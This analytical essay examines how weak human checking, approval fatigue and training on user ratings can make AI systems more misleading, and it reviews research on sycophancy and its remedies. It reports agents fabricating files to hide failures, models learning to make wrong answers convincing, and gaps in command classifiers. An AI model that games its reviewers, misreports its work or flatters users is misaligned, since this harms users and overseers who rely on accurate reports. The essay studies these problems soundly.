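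In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave human operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. But the operators learned the job by doing the routine parts. The more the system does, the less practice they get, and the less they know about what is going on when they have to step in. They also get the hardest cases, because the system has dealt with the easy ones.

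Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. But they identify a downside that is easy to overlook when deciding whether to check an answer.

The café owner can catch 80 per cent of her assistant's errors, and she sensibly stops checking when it is right 97 per cent of the time. Suppose that after two years without practice she would catch only 30 per cent. This costs her nothing while the assistant stays as accurate as it was. Then the tax rules change, and it is right only 85 per cent of the time. With her old skill, she could have started checking every answer again and let through only 30 errors in every 1,000 answers. Now 105 would get through, and each check would save her an average of $4.50 instead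 of $12. Each check costs $4, so she may reasonably decide not to bother.

She might have kept the skill if she had continued to check a few answers or done some of the work herself, although for two years that practice would have looked like a waste of time.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Most people have lost some skills by relying on machines and don't miss those skills. If the café owner's accounting software adds up her takings, her mental arithmetic may get slower without ever causing her a problem. Similarly, if the Turkish students will always have a chatbot at least as good as GPT-4, an exam without AI tests them for a situation they will rarely face, and it's fair to ask why their unaided scores matter.

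Some skills are steps towards others. Liu and colleagues point out that students who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra, even if they never add fractions by hand as adults. Rismanchian and colleagues describe using a calculator as cognitive offloading and pasting a whole problem into a chatbot as closer to cognitive surrender. They also say that calculators and search engines didn't reduce retention in this way, but their records begin in 2015, so they can't test that comparison.

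Somebody has to find out whether the tool is dependable, and keep checking as the tool and its uses change, so the skills needed for checking are an exception to the claim that losing a skill does no harm. For code written by AI, Shen and Tamkin list these skills as debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it. They think remembering exact syntax matters less, since a programmer can easily look it up. The gap in debugging is therefore their most worrying result, although they hadn't planned that comparison in advance and it needs repeating.

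People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves. The café owner can compare the software's total with her bank balance even if she can no longer add up a long column of figures. Not everyone has to keep the skill, because one good accountant can check the books of many cafés. But accountants start as beginners, and if the profession lets beginners delegate everything, it may later run short of people who can check.

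*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. The study's explanation is that competitions that forbid AI select for people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The study infers AI use from practice records and can't prove that AI slowed anyone down. If the explanation is right, employers could use tests taken without AI to find people who can still check an AI's work, but the tests alone wouldn't produce more of them.

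## How weaker checking feeds back into training and oversight

When the person who is supposed to check an AI system's work lacks the skill or energy to do it, errors get through. The developer may also receive her approval as a sign that the work was good. If the developer trains the next version on such approvals, poor checking can make the system worse.

### How careless approval could become a training signal

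Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI agents:

1. Overseers who approve an agent's actions for hours get tired or lose track of what it is doing. They accept an explanation because it reads well, where an alert overseer would have looked into it.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes. Companies often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object.
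3. Training on that record favours output that people approve easily, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out the complications.
4. Overseers then see less that they might question, so they check even less, and their next approvals tell the developer less about quality.

A developer can unintentionally make overseers less attentive by measuring approval instead of what it wants, which is correct work that someone has examined. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking, in which a system earns a higher score without doing the task better. Here, the system would do so by exploiting the weaknesses of the person scoring it.

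Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents hid their failures, such as by making up files or replacing a source they couldn't open. If overseers approve a made-up file but reject an honest admission of failure, training on their approvals will make such files more common. However, Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and didn't test it in an experiment.

### Plain reports and confident summaries

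Suppose an agent can write up its work either as plain reports or as confident summaries. Reviewers approve everything except the errors they catch, so:

Approval rate = 1 − error rate × share of errors caught

Undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

| Output | Contains an error | Errors caught | Approved | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reports | 10% | 70% | 93% | 3% |
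| Confident summaries | 15% | 30% | 95.5% | 10.5% |

Training on approval selects the summaries. The developer sees approval rise by 2.5 percentage points, while undetected errors more than triple. Training would still select the summaries if up to 23 per cent of them contained errors.

An agent can raise its approval rate by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to catch. How much it gains from making fewer errors depends on how many the reviewers catch. Suppose 10 per cent of its plain reports contain an error. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of those errors, halving the number of errors raises the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points. If they catch only 10 per cent, halving the number raises it by half a point.

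The formula also suggests that the loop could weaken. Suppose fatigue cuts both catch rates to a tenth, so that reviewers catch 7 per cent of the errors in reports and 3 per cent of those in summaries. Approval is then 99.3 per cent for reports and 99.55 per cent for summaries, and the developer would need about ten times as many reviews to detect the gap. Exhausted reviewers therefore push training towards summaries less strongly than half-attentive reviewers, who reject clumsy errors but approve polished ones. However, exhausted reviewers also barely reward accuracy, and about 15 per cent of the summaries now contain an error that nobody catches.

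### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this problem. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' output from before and after training.

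In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model that predicted people's verdicts on such arguments, and another learned from a reward model that predicted votes on a public chatbot leaderboard. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests.

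They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often these evaluators misjudged an output and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Training | Misjudged, before | Misjudged, after | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
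| Reading, leaderboard votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output. In one version of the reading task, people did worse than chance. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and put in at least as much effort as before. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

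The trained models' errors were harder to spot. Some answers backed a wrong choice with invented statistics or selective passages from the story. Wrong programs passed all the tests evaluators wrote, and their code was harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since examined the experiment's code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the model usually saw only about the first tenth of the story, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing, but couldn't teach it to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

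When Chandna and colleagues reran the leaderboard version with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. They then cut the stories again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention this.

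The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but we can no longer treat this as the normal result of training on human ratings. It better shows what happens when whoever gives the score can't see the facts. An overseer who approves a report without opening the files behind it is in a similar position. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll also worked on the experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users.

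### What 1.5 million Claude conversations show

In real products, researchers can look at which conversations users approve of. Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave people less in charge of their own lives:

| Potential for | What happens | Example |
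|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could leave the user with false beliefs | It confirms that a technical glitch proves someone is spying on the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | It declares her partner "toxic" and tells her to leave |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that express her values | It writes her romantic messages, and she sends them unchanged |

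The study measures "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or did next. To protect privacy, it used language models to rate each kind of potential in the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Among the severe cases, reality distortion potential was the most common kind, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but still above one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. In the reality distortion cases, the assistant rarely invented facts and more often validated what the user already believed.

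Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the harm, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

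Sharma and colleagues examined user approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-up rates were above average for moderate or severe potential of all three kinds, and where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. The rate was well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values.

This suggests that people rate harmful responses badly when they notice the harm but well when they don't. But the result follows partly from how the researchers identified these cases. They identified many of the harmful actions by signs of regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. They identified false beliefs partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and grateful people give good ratings.

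The researchers then tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would pass this preference on to a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest didn't clearly change the share that did this, so the reward model neither amplified nor corrected what users seemed to like. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the language model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

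These findings do not show that disempowering answers cause higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply. People who bring personal problems may also rate more generously, although the pattern held within each subject area.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, as we would expect if the loop were at work. But if better models gave users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, these conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback even if their number hadn't changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause, and they studied only Claude.

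### Approval fatigue

People who supervise agents have to approve many small steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. After many such requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if only one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99 per cent.

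A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with fatigue, though later commands may also have been harder to judge. But testers missed about five in six even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low blocking rate. They may not have understood the commands, or may have trusted the agent from the beginning.

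Mitchell and colleagues give other reasons why overseers miss problems. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and experienced programmers save time by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Yet Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. Another possible explanation is that plans need changing more often than single commands do.

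An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for several subscription plans. The company says automatic review did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent works for longer without interruption, so an independent test would be valuable.

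An approval that lets a command run affects later models only if a developer also uses it to train or select them.

### Gradual disempowerment

People can lose control of institutions in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual disempowerment* that as AI becomes more capable, it will displace people from their roles in the economy, culture and other parts of society. Those parts of society will then depend less on people, and people will find it harder to keep them in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, add an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work doesn't reflect their members' values.

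Sharma and colleagues give the example of a resident who wants to protect a forest from a development project. She is short of time, so she asks an assistant to write her public comment, and the draft misrepresents her position. If officials then use another assistant to summarise thousands of comments, and the council votes after reading only the summary, everyone saves time and keeps their formal rights, but the residents' views have less influence on the result. If officials choose the summarising tool by how clear its summaries seem, they may select confident errors, just as the reviewers of the agent's reports did.

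Whether this leads to a lasting loss of control depends partly on what competition rewards. Customers can leave a firm whose products they dislike, and voters can remove a council. Ministers have long signed papers they didn't read, and courts, journalists and elections have corrected some of the mistakes. But these corrections require people who check independently, and journalists and voters would be more likely to miss the same errors as officials if they all relied on the same assistants.

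The Claude.ai data can't be used to test this argument, because it covers single conversations and not institutions over time. Gradual disempowerment can also happen without careless checking, as when an employer replaces a worker who has sound judgement with an AI system because the system is cheaper.

### Which links have researchers observed?

There is some evidence for most links in the loop, but it comes from different systems and different people.

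| Link | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers catch less as they go on | Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Other differences between early and late commands might explain it |
| People approve of output that could mislead them | Above-average thumbs-up rates on Claude.ai | No comparison with other replies to the same user |
| Developers train on approval | OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data before the GPT-4o update | The weight of the signal is unknown |
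| Training makes errors harder to catch | Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong output | The training withheld facts needed to reward correct answers |
| Output that is harder to check makes people check less | No direct evidence | Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't reduce their effort |

The last link, in which people put less effort into checking, would turn a single bad round of training into a loop. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to find the truth, so their effort may be a poor guide to how hard a programmer tries five hours into a shift. If people keep trying as hard as before, training could still make a system more misleading, but the decline in scrutiny would not reinforce itself.

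None of these studies followed one system through a full round. To do so, a developer could have some reviewers work short shifts and others long ones, train a copy of the same agent on each group's approvals, and ask rested experts to count the errors in each copy's work. The original reviewers would then supervise the new copies, and the developer would measure whether those reviewers checked less than before.

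### Does AI-generated feedback break the loop?

Developers increasingly use AI systems to judge answers in training. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. But AI judges don't get tired. In the example of reports and summaries, a consistent judge that caught 70 per cent of errors in both formats would approve 93 per cent of the plain reports and 89.5 per cent of the summaries, so training would favour the reports instead.

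If the judge caught only 30 per cent of the errors in summaries, however, training would favour the summaries, as it did with human reviewers. An AI judge can have this weakness because its developer trained it on human choices, gave it poor instructions or left out facts it needed. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task scored answers automatically but couldn't check them against the story. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter out harmful examples, their booking chatbot learned a subtler way to hide its failures.

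AI feedback therefore removes the part of the loop that depends on fatigue, but people still have to check the AI judge. This is probably an improvement, because a few rested experts can examine one judge more thoroughly than millions of users can examine their own conversations. The experts would have to keep examining the judge as the agent changes. The classifier for Claude Code missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If a developer rewarded an agent for getting commands past that classifier, training could make commands like the ones it missed more common.

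## Changing what the system is trained to do

Developers who don't trust users' immediate reactions could instead score the system on later ratings or on how well it follows written rules or users' stated wishes, or they could penalise it for changing people. Each approach would remove some of the reward for flattery, but would also rely on a judgement that can be wrong, such as a forecast of consequences or a guess about how someone would have changed without the system.

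### Asking once the consequences are known

Suppose the café owner asks about an espresso machine that has a 30 per cent chance of suiting her café. Buying it is worth 10 to her if it suits and −10 if it doesn't. If the assistant tells her the true chance, she expects a purchase to lose her 4, so she doesn't buy and ends up with 0. If the assistant persuades her that the chance is 90 per cent, she expects to gain 8 and buys. If she rates the advice by what she expects to gain, the false answer scores 8 and the honest one scores 0. If she rates it by what she actually gained, after using any machine she bought, the false answer scores −4 on average and the honest one still scores 0.

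Real outcomes can take months to arrive, and it would be hard to justify letting people make bad purchases just to collect ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulate the outcomes. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and the method works like this:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a product.
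2. A language model acting as a "world model" predicts what happens next, for instance whether the product meets the user's needs.
3. An evaluator sees this outcome and only then judges the chatbot's advice.
4. Training makes the better-rated advice more likely.

The world model's prediction doesn't depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making a product sound better than it is.

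Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as chatbots that advise shoppers, while a larger model played the customers, predicted the outcomes and gave the ratings. When the larger model gave ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the real benefit to customers fell. One chatbot learned to claim that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. The researchers then had 200 people make pretend purchases with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

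| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training lowered immediate ratings by 0.05 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

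Shopping for a product with one clear requirement is an easy case, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. Hindsight training also had only a small effect on sycophancy in general, with a sycophancy score of 66.7 per cent on a standard test, compared with 68.5 per cent for the original model.

The simulation can also introduce errors. If the world model wrongly gave the espresso machine a 70 per cent chance of suiting the café, a chatbot would earn an average of 4 points for every owner it talked into buying one. Hindsight ratings collected as they were in the study with people also wouldn't expose a chatbot that talked customers out of a good purchase, because participants who bought nothing received no further information. The booking chatbot that learned to discourage trips could have scored well on such ratings.

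Hindsight feedback also relies on the user still wanting the same thing when the outcome arrives. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction could instead learn to soothe her worries about her health. She would eat badly and still give it excellent ratings, however long the developer waited to ask. OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness.

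### Penalising preference shifts

A developer could also make it costly for the system to change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a way to do this using the records that platforms already have. A model learns from past choices how users' preferences develop, then predicts how they would develop under a new recommender. Training scores each item a user picks in three ways and adds the results:

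Score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by "natural" preferences

The natural preferences are those the user would have developed with a feed that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Suppose a recommender turns a jazz fan into a fan of celebrity gossip. Showing her gossip gets a full score on the first term, which uses her current preferences, but a low score on the second, which uses her original ones. It also gets a low score on the third, which uses her natural preferences, unless she would have come to like gossip anyway.

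The researchers tested this on simulated users over ten steps. The table gives the totals for three recommenders when the researchers knew exactly how the users' preferences changed.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
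| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty protected the users' original tastes but lowered engagement by 30 per cent. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies would consider it so. A company whose recommender optimises only one step ahead would lose about 8 per cent of its engagement by switching to the penalised one.

Real platforms can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the training and scoring with their learned model of users. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the manipulative one's total on the three measures, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. That recommender would therefore have passed if a company had set a pass mark of 5.

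These figures don't predict what would happen on a real platform, because the researchers deliberately built a simulation that rewarded changing people's preferences. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as a listener discovering jazz. And there is no obvious equivalent of the random feed for a chatbot, because random replies wouldn't show how someone would have developed without the chatbot.

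### Written rules and separate scores

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out principles for how its models should behave, including honesty. A written rule affects a model only if training rewards the model for following it. In its statement on the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that it taught models to apply these principles partly with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, those ratings work against training the model to be honest.

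A developer can protect accuracy by setting a minimum score for it instead of making it one part of a weighted average. In the earlier example, the candid answer about the café scored 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and the flattering one scored 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the developer rejects every answer with a quality score below 0.7 and uses approval only to choose among the rest. The candid answer then wins, however much users like the flattering one. But this method depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader misses the flaws in the plan and gives the flattering answer 0.75 for quality, both answers pass and the flattering one wins on approval.

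Well-meant rules can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values and picked 20, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising a value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing it. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so most rules about kindness may be harmless. Developers should still test the wording of a rule before training on it.

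Training for approval may not cause most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers that a rater or judge would prefer. On a test of social sycophancy, imitation training raised scores by 27 to 35 percentage points. Preference training then changed them by −2.4 to +4.0 points.

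This weakens the case that users' reactions cause flattery, but it doesn't rule out approval as a cause. Developers often train models on example answers written by other models, which may have learned to flatter from approval. We also can't tell from the three models how much flattery a company adds by training on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Rewarding a model for correct answers that a program can verify doesn't necessarily teach it to be candid about politics or somebody's business plan. Yang and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 model echoed the user's opinions on 81.8 per cent of questions before its last training stage, which used this kind of reward, and on 93.5 per cent afterwards.

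### Are newer models less sycophantic?

In an independent test, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and the way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend in either direction among models released since 2024.

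*The Granularity Gap* (2026) finds that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose and then fell across three generations, with the latest no better than the earliest. The mean score was 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where higher is worse.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight more recent models in longer conversations where a simulated user pushed back over five messages. Grok 4.6 gave in, flattered the user or otherwise slanted its answers in 26 per cent of the scenarios, the lowest rate. GPT-6 Astra did so in 27 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 64 per cent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed. About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all came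 after the first reply, so a company that tests only single answers would miss most of them.

### When a correction goes too far

A developer can train a system to disagree more without making it more accurate. If 70 per cent of the café owner's claims are right, an assistant that always agrees with her is right 70 per cent of the time, and one that always disagrees is right 30 per cent.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to change its answer only for good reasons. The instruction helped the model keep correct answers under pressure from a user, but didn't make it more accurate without that pressure. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the model finished with the right one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the instruction. On general knowledge questions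 with no user pressure, it scored 53 per cent with the instruction and 54 per cent without it.

A model told to stand firm could become stubborn. Pulipaka and colleagues checked for this and found no case in which a model refused to update when the user gave good evidence, but they did find coldness. In their test, a model fails on warmth if, for example, it ignores a user's distress or misrepresents what she said. The table shows how often two of the models failed under different instructions.

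| Model and instructions | Failed through sycophancy | Failed on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | Under 2% |

The combined instructions avoid most of the coldness but lead to somewhat more sycophancy. The researchers tuned them by hand to do well on this test, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. All of these results come from instructions, and training might have different effects. Pulipaka and colleagues say no training-stage fix has been established yet.

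Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the chatbot. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, though people exchanged about as many messages with it. In a separate writing task with 198 people, emails written with its feedback were not detectably better than those written with feedback from the other versions. Users therefore approved of it considerably less and got no measurable benefit from it, although accepting bad advice had few consequences for them in either task. The researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. If it was the tone, a warmer version might regain much of the lost approval.

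More flattery doesn't necessarily win more approval. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. On five-point scales, users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Current chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users like, as we'd expect if companies have tuned them for approval. If so, a developer would gain nothing by adding flattery but could lose a lot by removing it carelessly.

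The potential gains can also be exaggerated. The ordinary chatbot in that experiment offered 63 per cent more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Yet people who used it moved away from those leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations relative to people who decided alone, and their answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate. Even one-sided advice brought up points they had missed. People would lose that benefit if a colder assistant drove them away. None of these studies measured retention on a real product, so we don't know how many would leave.

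### Whose view of the user's good?

Every target so far requires the developer to decide what is good for users, and even a simple definition can be paternalistic. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a customer whose purchase met her requirement got a benefit score equal to the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid. Someone who happily paid twice that lowest price for a television she found beautiful would score 0.5, as if she had chosen poorly. The penalty for preference shifts has a similar bias, because it treats keeping one's old tastes as safe.

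Developers could ask users to make more of these decisions. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it was building ways for users to choose between several default personalities and to give feedback during a conversation. Users could already write standing instructions, so the café owner could tell ChatGPT to look for flaws in her plans.

But users can ask for flattery too, and a company that follows users' stated wishes would have to decide whether to follow that one. Telling a chatbot about oneself may also have unintended effects. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Many personalisation features supply this kind of background, though a profile is different from an explicit request for criticism.

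### Steering by behaviour, or by a button

Without such controls, people have to steer a system through what they click on and ignore. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses how hard this is. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a reflective self decides whether to start on an item, and an impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm in the model is designed to maximise engagement, and it uses each choice to infer the user's type.

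One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to 12 songs in a row when the app starts with the singer, but only 4 when it starts with calm music. If she always accepts both, the app gets more listening by starting with the singer. Starting with calm music gets more listening only if she accepts the singer less than a third of the time, because a third of 12 is 4. To be offered calm music, she therefore has to keep turning down songs she enjoys.

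Refusing the singer is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that a calm session is worth 3 to her, a session with the singer is worth 1, and the app switches after she has refused the singer four times. Over T recommendations, refusing gives her 3(T − 4) and accepting everything gives her T, so refusing is better for her only if she looks more than six recommendations ahead. Shirali proves that the full model also has such a critical horizon. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm, while the algorithm steers the others towards its own goal. Users with different tastes also affect what the app offers her. If many of them really do want the singer, she has to do more to show that she's different.

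A signal that takes a little effort to send can shorten the horizon. The app could have a button that does nothing for her directly and takes 0.5 in effort to press, so someone content with the singer wouldn't bother. If one press is enough to change the recommendations, she can listen to the singer that time and get calm music from then on. She earns 0.5 + 3(T − 1), which is more than she would earn by accepting everything, as long as there are at least two recommendations.

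Shirali's results are theoretical, and they assume that the algorithm has already learned how users behave. They also leave the algorithm's objective unchanged. Playing calm music doesn't help an app maximise listening time if the user presses the button but would listen to the singer anyway. To give her control over the target, the company would have to include her stated wish in the score. In this example, that means accepting 4 songs instead of 12, in the hope that she comes back more often because the app plays what she asked for.

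## Interfaces and working practices that keep people checking

An assistant trained on a better target will still sometimes be wrong, so users need to notice its mistakes. Interfaces can help by making users think before they accept an answer, and employers can help by deciding who reviews an AI's work, for how long, and what reviewers gain by approving it.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

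A cognitive forcing function interrupts someone at the moment of decision, so that they work through a problem instead of going with their first impression. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch their own mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for use with AI advice.

In one study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI gave advice, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants had to record their own answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

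| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. They may therefore have rejected some good advice along with the bad, although a gap that small could be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly.

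Cognitive forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the ingredient to remove from 8 to 29 per cent among people who enjoy thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest. The share who also picked the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent in the first group, but only from 3 to 6 per cent in the second, which wasn't a significant gain.

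Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Participants found these designs more complex, but their average rating for wanting to use them often was 3.62 out of 5, not significantly different from 3.78 for the ordinary designs. The claim rests mostly on a correlation. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the AI less, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes.

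### What later trials found

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants from witness statements. People who saw a wrong AI assessment before judging were less accurate than those who judged first. But the wrong assessment couldn't have misled people who hadn't yet seen it. A harder test is whether they keep a correct answer after seeing it.

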